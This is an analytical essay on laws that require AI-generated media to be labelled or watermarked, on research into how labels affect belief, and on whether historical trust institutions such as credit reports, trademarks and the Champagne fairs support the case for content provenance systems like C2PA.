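China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025. A generating service must add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata that names the service. On a picture, the visible label's lettering must be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shorter side. Platforms must read the metadata of uploaded files. They label a file as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds only traces of AI. A user may ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for six months. The rules also ban removing or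 forging labels and supplying tools for doing so.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. AI providers must put hidden information in the pictures, sound and video their systems generate, including the provider's name, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free checking tool and let users add a visible label, though users don't have to add one. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation.

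California's 2025 amendment requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to show people the provenance data in a file from 1 January 2027, and bars them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must record provenance by default, as far as technically feasible, and let users choose whether to include it. The state will then require support for records of genuine pictures as well as artificial ones, which would raise the share of genuine photographs that reach viewers with a credential.

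India amended its internet rules in February 2026, and the new duties began on 20 February. They cover synthetic sound and pictures that people would probably mistake for a real person or event. A service that lets people create such material must label it prominently and embed a permanent identifier where feasible. Social networks with at least five million Indian users must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the material if it is. A network that knowingly ignores these duties can lose its legal immunity for what its users post.

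India's draft rules of October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture, or the first tenth of a recording. The government dropped this requirement after companies objected. A six-second warning at the start of a one-minute audio clip would have been hard to miss, but few legitimate producers would have wanted to use it.

### The first months of enforcement

Indicator's two audits of how platforms label AI posts took place before the European and Californian duties applied, so they show what companies did voluntarily. Repeating them now would show what the legal duties have added, but the European grace period for older systems, which include most of the popular generators, ended only on 2 December.

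China has had longer to enforce its rules. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The campaign shows that the authorities are willing to punish people for missing labels, but the share of unlabelled material it caught can't be calculated, because nobody knows how much there was.

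Europe's weak point may be the national authorities, which do most of the enforcement. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, only eight member states had named their single contact point for AI supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Poland's new AI office began work on 28 October, with powers to inspect firms, order them to stop using a system, and fine them. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese report, describes it as the first such national body in the EU to be fully set up, and adds that common technical standards for marking are still in preparation. Until those standards are settled, an authority can punish a company for adding no mark but can hardly punish it for using the wrong one.

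### What a label does to belief

Learning that something is artificial does not necessarily make people better judges of whether it is true. Altay and Gilardi showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI. People believed a headline less when it was labeled as AI-generated, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was only about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

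The wording of a label also matters. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on social media posts with more than 7,500 Americans. All of them reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the content as AI-generated hardly changed how willing people were to like or share it. Walter Pasquarelli, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Uuk, holds instead that engagement falls significantly once people know something is AI-made. What people say they would do in a survey could easily differ from what they do on a real feed.

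A label saying that AI wrote an argument may not make it any less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, yet people who learned that an AI had written the message were persuaded about as much as those who thought a human expert had. This is defensible, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it means that labels won't do much to stop machine-written propaganda.

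Deepfakes are harder to address with labels. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people videos in which somebody appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Giving some participants a specific warning that the video was fake helped, but many still treated the person as guilty, including some who accepted that the video was a deepfake. Labelling a defamatory deepfake is therefore not a substitute for taking it down.

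Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 pictures come from AI, that 50 of those are meant to deceive, and that the other 9,000 pictures are honest photographs. If a labelling law gets labels onto 90 per cent of the harmless AI pictures and 10 per cent of the deceptive ones, 860 pictures carry a label, and five of them, or about 0.6 per cent, are deceptive. Of the 9,140 pictures without a label, 45 are deceptive, or about 0.5 per cent. A viewer who trusts labelled pictures less than the others therefore gains almost no protection from deception. The law still helps viewers a good deal in judging origin, because an unlabelled picture has a 1.5 per cent chance of having come from AI, compared with 10 per cent for any picture without the law.

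### The argument over compulsion

The first argument for compulsory labels is that a firm that labels voluntarily can lose business to rivals that don't. If a label reduces an advertiser's clicks by a tenth, an agency that alone labels its pictures will lose clients, even if every agency would be content with a rule that bound them all. A law can then introduce labels that most of the industry would accept but that no firm will adopt on its own.

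A marking rule also makes enforcement simpler. A regulator needs to show only that a company's generator produced pictures without the mark, which anyone can test, rather than that somebody used an artificial picture to deceive. The rule also reaches people who meant no deception but didn't bother to say where a picture came from. They probably account for far more unlabelled AI pictures than fraudsters do.

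The main objection to compulsory labels is that they burden honest people while dishonest people ignore them. The propagandists behind the Doppelganger campaign, who copied newspapers' websites, would have been very unlikely to add an icon. If a charity illustrates a true story with a labelled AI picture, readers may believe the story less, as they did in the experiments. The Merchandise Marks Act had the same fault, since a merchant who openly described his silk in English was delayed at the port, while one who sent his goods unmarked was not.

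The required form of a label can also do more damage than the fact it discloses. In the 1890s New Hampshire allowed the sale of margarine only if it was dyed pink, which pleased dairy farmers. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in 1898. More recently, a California law on election deepfakes required satirists to label their work in lettering as large as any other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement with a synthetic version of her voice, sued. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law, partly because the notice would have filled Kohls's whole screen.

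These objections are much stronger against visible labels than against hidden marks. A hidden mark is little burden to an honest user because most viewers will never look for it, but a fact-checker can use it to learn which company's system made the picture. The EU requires hidden marks broadly and visible labels only for deepfakes and some unreviewed text, so most harmless AI pictures avoid the stigma. But if platforms turn every hidden mark into a visible label, as China already requires, a retouched holiday photograph and a forged confession could carry the same "AI" label.

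## Does the history support the case for provenance?

Supporters of signed records can point out that credit reports, trademarks and certificates helped strangers trade. Their argument from history has five steps.

1. AI-generated content gives viewers the same problem that strangers gave traders.
2. Credit reporting, trademarks and certification solved that problem.
3. They solved it through features that we can identify.
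4. Provenance systems have those features, or could acquire them.
5. So provenance will restore trust in digital media.

Somebody who rejects one of the first four steps may still believe the conclusion for other reasons, but can't cite the history for it.

### A forged invoice and a viral video

*Online Consumer Protection*, from the American law and economics research centre ICLE, describes sham company fraud. A criminal sets up a company whose name resembles a real one, opens a bank account and sends out invoices for goods that don't exist. He moves the money as soon as it arrives, then closes the company. ICLE notes that generative AI and instant payments have made this old fraud cheaper to commit.

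The firm that receives such an invoice is in much the same position as Akerlof's car buyer. It wants to know the truth, can't tell a false invoice by looking, and loses money if it guesses wrong. It also has good reason to pay to have invoices verified. If a firm receives 2,000 invoices a year, and one in 1,000 is a forgery that would cost it $20,000, it can expect to lose $40,000 a year. Verifying them all at $2 each would cost $4,000.

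Knowing who sent an invoice also settles most of the question of whether to trust it. If the real supplier signs its invoices, the firm can reject an impostor's. The supplier may still bill for goods it never sent, but the firm can compare the bill with what arrived, and the signature is evidence of who sent it. A signature helps less when an unfamiliar company signs with its own valid key. ICLE suggests company registries that verify the real owners in such cases. It also reports that fraud fell in Estonia and Norway after they introduced digital identities, though other changes may have contributed.

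If a video spreads a week before an election in which a candidate seems to mock her own voters, a viewer who wrongly believes it loses almost nothing, because one vote rarely decides an election and the damage falls on the candidate. Car buyers who expect lemons stop buying, but viewers of false videos have no such reason to stop watching. Unlike car buyers, who never want a lemon, some viewers will want the video to be true and will share it because it makes an opponent look bad.

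Better proof of origin may not persuade these viewers. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argues that whether people believe a false picture or recording does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. The video could also be genuine and still mislead. A rival campaign could cut the sentence that showed the candidate was joking and sign the edited video in its own name. The signature would be valid, and the credential might record the cut without showing what was removed.

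However, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues found in 2021 that most people thought it important to share only accurate news, and that asking Twitter users to judge the accuracy of a single headline slightly improved the quality of the news they shared afterwards. But a viewer who scrolls past 2,000 clips a month would need nearly three hours a month to spend five seconds on each credential, and would have no $40,000 loss to avoid by checking.

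The comparison with trade works better for people with something at stake, such as a candidate shown in a false video or a newspaper that would have to apologise for running it. The few kosher consumers who read ingredient lists protect the rest, and journalists might protect viewers in the same way. But kosher buyers benefit automatically, while viewers who have already enjoyed a false video may never see the correction.

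### Did the institutions create the trust?

"Production of Trust" (1986), by the sociologist Lynne Zucker, is a well-known account of how American business came to rely on institutions. *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005) explains that Zucker distinguished three sources of trust between 1840 and 1920. People could trust someone because of past dealings, whether their own or those they had heard about. They could trust someone who resembled them in family background or ethnicity. Or they could rely on formal structures, such as professional membership, banks and legal regulation, which don't depend on knowing the person.

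Zucker argued that immigration, migration within the country and frequent business failures weakened older kinds of trust, and that formal institutions took their place. The period she studied covers the growth of the Mercantile Agency, federal trademark law and Underwriters Laboratories, so her account fits the history well. But trade between strangers was also growing. The institutions may have made that trade possible, or the trade may have made them profitable to run.

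American wholesalers were already selling on credit to distant storekeepers before the Mercantile Agency opened, so the agency can't have created long-distance credit, though it may have helped it grow. The evidence from Shanghai is better because the trademark law arrived suddenly, but most of the measured effect there was a decline among firms accused of imitation.

Other things changed in the same decades. *Lawyers as Trusted Agents in Nineteenth-Century American Commerce* (2019) argues that economists have overlooked the influence of fiduciary law, which obliges people such as agents and trustees to put their clients' interests first. *Selling Trust in the Oyster Cellars of Antebellum America* suggests that hotels, saloons and oyster cellars built trust just as credit agencies did. Nobody has measured how much the law or these venues contributed. A modern programme that copies only the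 credit agency may therefore leave out part of what made it useful.

In *Trust*, an essay on how economists and historians use the word, Guinnane argues that economic questions don't need the concept. He says its useful parts are information and the ability to impose sanctions. This makes the second step easier to test, because a historian can look into who knew what about a merchant and who could punish him.

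### Medieval merchants

Economists have studied medieval cases in which merchants supplied both without a state. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from Italy, Flanders and elsewhere traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant could cheat someone and leave before the victim found out, and the fair's judges had little power over him once he was home.

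In the model, a judge keeps a record of merchants who have ignored a judgment. Before each deal, a merchant pays the judge to look up the other party. If the other party then cheats him, he can bring a complaint and the judge can award damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but if he refuses, merchants who look him up later will learn of it and avoid him.

Suppose a merchant earns 10 pounds at each fair and pays 1 pound for the judge's information. If interest is 10 per cent from one fair to the next, his future trade is worth 9/0.1 = 90 pounds to him today. He will pay damages of up to 90 pounds rather than lose it, so the judge can deter a fraud that would gain him 50. If the information cost 6 pounds, his future trade would be worth only 40 pounds, and the same fraud would be worthwhile. Whatever the information costs, the threat of losing future trade does not deter a merchant on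 his last visit.

In the model, merchants also have a reason to check. A merchant can use the court only if he asked about his partner before the deal, so checking protects him as well as the community. Provenance systems lack such a rule. A bank could introduce one for invoices by refunding victims of fraud only if they had checked the signature, but a social network has no comparable benefit to withhold from someone who believes a false video. Milgrom and colleagues also considered a judge who threatens to damage honest merchants' reputations unless they pay him. They found that the system could survive some of these threats, but did not try to cover them all.

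*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) disputes the history behind the model. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts and appointed fair-wardens in the 1170s. By the 1260s the wardens could fine people, confiscate their goods and imprison them. In 1242–43, when men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. Town and church courts competed with the count's, and in 1278 a Florentine merchant chose the mayor's court at Provins.

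This evidence is hard to reconcile with fairs that ran on private judges alone. The model still shows that such a system could work under certain conditions, but it has lost its best historical example. The evidence also makes cause and effect harder to separate. The counts protected merchants because the fairs brought in a great deal of revenue, and that protection attracted more merchants, so trade and institutions probably strengthened each other.

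The economist Avner Greif made a similar argument about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. A trader in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them and lie about the price. Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired only one another and never employed an agent who had cheated any of them.

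*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) replied that none of Greif's examples showed such a coalition at work, and that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts. The authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif answered in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the surviving documents, analysed as a whole, show that the law played only a marginal role in disputes between merchants and their agents. A later version of Edwards and Ogilvie's article accepts that some traders did form a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally.

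The argument over the Maghribis is less settled than the one over the fairs. Both sides agree that traders shared information about one another and that cheats risked punishment, but they disagree about how much of the punishment came from courts. C2PA can remove a company from its list, much as a coalition expels a member, but neither the Maghribis nor the fairs provide firm evidence that expulsion from a private list is enough without courts.

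### The schemes that nobody remembers

People mostly choose institutions that lasted as models. If twenty schemes for building trust began in a century and four survived, a historian who studied only those four would conclude that such schemes always work.

The web has produced several failures in a short time, including P3P, a format in which a site could state its privacy policy for browsers to read. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for websites, approved P3P in 2002, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer used it to decide which tracking files to block. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined the P3P statements on 33,139 websites and found errors on 11,176 of them. Some sites evidently used invalid statements to keep the browser from blocking their tracking files. Browser makers later dropped support for the format.

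Extended Validation certificates were closer to a credential badge. From 2007, browsers displayed a company's name in green beside the web address if a certificate issuer had checked the company's legal identity. Chrome and Firefox removed the green name in 2019, after Google's researchers found that users behaved no differently when it was missing. The companies had paid for the check, and it was often sound, but few customers looked at the name.

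Comparing failures with successes also helps show which features matter. Underwriters Laboratories and TRUSTe both had a visible mark, a well-known name and fees from the firms they certified, so these features alone can't explain why Underwriters Laboratories succeeded and TRUSTe failed. The comparison suggests that strict testing, and insurers with a stake in it, explain the difference. A few comparisons of this kind can support that judgement but can't prove it.

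### Seven features

The table compares the three institutions with C2PA's Content Credentials, Apple's Reference Image mode and the watermarks that AI companies add to their output. A feature is rated strong if it works for most users, partial if it works for some or has a serious gap, and weak if it is nearly absent. The scores are judgements based on each scheme's record.

| Feature | Credit reports | Trademarks | Certification | Content Credentials | Apple Reference Image | AI watermarks |
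|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Strong: the file follows a borrower to a new town | Strong: a maker can keep its name for generations | Strong: Underwriters Laboratories has had its name since 1901 | Partial: they name companies and products, but rarely people | Weak: all pictures share one signature | Partial: they identify the AI company, not its user |
| Punishment of false use | Partial: defaulters lose credit, but agencies often escaped liability for false reports | Strong: courts can fine or imprison counterfeiters | Strong: the certifier can sue or withdraw approval | Partial: issuers can revoke certificates, but some tools ignored this | Partial: Apple can revoke a picture or a sensor, but not punish a person | Partial: China bans removing marks, and the EU can fine firms that omit them |
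| A voucher with something to lose | Partial: agencies could lose subscribers, but lenders bore the bad debts | Strong: a maker that cheats loses future sales | Partial: insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories' mistakes, but TRUSTe lost little | Partial: signers have names to protect, but viewers seldom trace a mistake | Strong: Apple vouches for every picture itself | Weak: a missed mark costs the AI company little |
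| Independence | Partial: lenders paid, but reporters had their own interests | Weak: the maker vouches for its own goods | Partial: an outsider checks, but the firm usually pays | Partial: a coalition approves products, but their makers help to run it | Weak: Apple makes the phone and signs the result | Weak: AI companies usually mark and check their own output |
| Correction of errors | Partial: American consumers have had rights since 1970, but businesses lack them | Partial: courts can decide disputes, at great expense | Partial: assayers could retest silver, but TRUSTe acted on no complaints | Weak: Nikon's users could not restore their credentials | Weak: a secret model helps to decide revocations | Weak: an accused person can't inspect the key |
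| Visibility at the moment of choice | Partial: lenders had to look, and many looked too late | Strong: the name is on the packet | Strong: the symbol is on the packet or in the window | Weak: platforms often remove or hide the record | Weak: viewers need the reference image and software that reads it | Partial: platforms turn some hidden marks into labels |
| Wide coverage | Strong: one agency rated over a million businesses by 1890 | Strong: most packaged goods have one | Partial: common on electrical goods, rare elsewhere | Weak: few genuine photographs reach viewers with one | Weak: only two phone models offer it | Partial: large AI companies add them, but home-run models need not |

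None of the old institutions had all seven features. Trademarks did well in Shanghai even though makers vouched for their own goods. Credit reporting grew for well over a century before American consumers could correct their files, and its ratings sold widely without good evidence that they predicted failure. So an institution can succeed commercially without solving its users' problem.

The Gujarat pollution audits are the only case here in which researchers deliberately changed some of these features and compared the results. They tested the features together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The third step of the argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for any single feature.

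The fourth step depends heavily on the words "could acquire". Content Credentials are weak on visibility and coverage, but platforms and phone makers could improve both, and California's law will soon push them to do so. Few people use the current tools. ICLE reported that the Chrome extension for reading credentials had about 1,000 users, but also noted that encryption spread slowly until the internet company Cloudflare offered it free in 2014.

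Other features conflict with one another. A photographer who wants a lasting reputation needs pictures that people can link together, while one who documents police violence may need pictures that nobody can link. Apple's design favors the second photographer, which explains its weak score for identity. More time or money won't remove the conflict. C2PA lets people choose between the two, but a signature that doesn't name the photographer can't help build their record.

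Lovén argues that societies should build provenance as a commons, a shared resource that its users govern, because systems built as commercial products use up public trust without renewing it. The Champagne fairs offer some support. According to Ogilvie's *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, they flourished while rulers provided services to everyone and declined when rulers reserved those services for privileged groups. But Underwriters Laboratories and the kosher agencies were private and still earned trust, so open access and outside scrutiny may matter more than ownership.

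### How newspapers stopped faking photographs

Even a system with all seven features might not be what keeps fakery in check. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that social norms contained faked photographs in the past, and that people now turn too quickly to technology for a solution.

Faking is nearly as old as photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits that seemed to include ghosts, a New York newspaper asked "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert hired actors to pose as the revolutionaries of the Paris Commune, pasted the revolutionaries' heads onto the actors' bodies, and sold the results as photographs of real atrocities. Film-makers recreated naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'".

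Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher's account of how American newspapers changed. In the 1880s reporters routinely invented details to make a story livelier, and "fake" was a neutral word for the technique. By the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as professionals committed to facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers later did the same, promising to tell the truth and condemning colleagues who altered pictures.

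Habgood-Coote explains this by comparing a photograph to a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, though not on any one of them in particular. A viewer similarly relies on a whole practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks trust in photography survived digital editing because manipulation in news and forensic work "is unprofessional, and is punished". Fakes weaken the practice but do not change the kind of knowledge it gives.

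He therefore proposes making "deepfake" a term of disgrace, as "fake" became one. He also suggests banning forums that share deepfakes, removing the profit from deepfake pornography and taking down the tools, which might cost less than developing detectors. His precedent is the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people.

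The history is a useful correction, but news photographers had employers and colleagues who knew them by name. An editor could dismiss a photographer who faked a picture, and the others would hear of it. In Guinnane's terms, the norm worked because people had information and could punish violators, but an anonymous account can avoid being identified or punished. Even in the 1920s, the norm did not restrain everyone. The New York Evening Graphic printed "composographs", staged and pasted pictures of current scandals, because its readers liked them.

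Signed records could also help to enforce such a norm. If a photographer's signed original shows an empty street and the published version shows a crowd, the editor can see that somebody added the people. Without the original, a colleague might only suspect it. Signed records don't help, however, if nobody minds that the picture is false.

Some of Habgood-Coote's evidence is out of date. He pointed to clumsy 2022 videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin to show that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, and software can now produce much better ones cheaply. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* uses the same argument about norms to explain why the collapse of trust expected in 2018 did not happen. The argument is fair for predictions made before the tools were good, but it can't show what will happen now that they are.

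The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes seriously threaten knowledge because videos carry less information as fakes become more common. Habgood-Coote regards this as a difference of degree, but it could still be a very large one.

Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that an official took a bribe, and then an anonymous video shows him taking it. If he took the bribe, there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody would have filmed it. If he didn't, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody would have faked the video. The video should make you about 96 per cent sure that he took the bribe. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 10 per cent, the same video should make you only about 21 per cent sure. Provenance could restore much of the lost confidence if a forger found it hard to get a valid camera signature, and if the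 person who filmed the bribe was able and willing to use one.

### Sources people already trust

Provenance may seem unnecessary because readers who care about accuracy mostly ask who published something. A credential on the file adds little for someone watching a report on a broadcaster's own website. The browser has checked the site's certificate, so the viewer already knows where the report came from. The broadcaster's staff have also decided whether to believe the footage, as the BBC's did with footage of the killings in Cameroon.

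*Why watermarking deepfakes is useless, and what we should do instead*, an opinion piece, starts from the same idea but reaches the opposite conclusion about signatures. It compares AI labels to a law requiring counterfeiters to print "fake" on their money. It argues that publishers should sign their work because viewers need to know who sent a video, and that people who need a pseudonym could sign under it and build a record.

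This is a good reply for material that leaves the publisher's site. A clip on social media may carry a broadcaster's logo that anyone could have added, and the Doppelganger campaign copied whole newspaper websites. A signature would keep the broadcaster's name attached to the clip if the platform preserved and displayed it. Signatures could also help the broadcaster's staff judge pictures from strangers before publishing them.

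A signature can't prevent a reputable source from making mistakes. In March 2022 British news outlets, relying on a report by the agency PA Media, covered Prince William's visit to the Ukrainian Cultural Centre in London. Daily Philosophy's *Deepfakes, deception, and distrust* recounts that thousands of people condemned him as a racist because they believed he had contrasted the war in Ukraine with conflicts in Africa and Asia, which Britons were supposedly more used to seeing. A signature on the original story would have been valid, but it took footage of the visit to correct the error. The footage showed him saying that it was "very alien" to see war in Europe, but not making the comparison.

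The philosopher Regina Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for this reason. People can use them to correct what others say, and people speak more carefully when they know a recording might prove them wrong. Habgood-Coote doubts that everything depends on recordings, since several independent witnesses can correct one another. But often there is only one reporter, and a recording that people can rely on is then valuable.

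Proof of the source also persuades only people who trust that source. Gallup found in 2025 that 28 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. Some of the others may see proof that a broadcaster published a video as a reason to doubt it.
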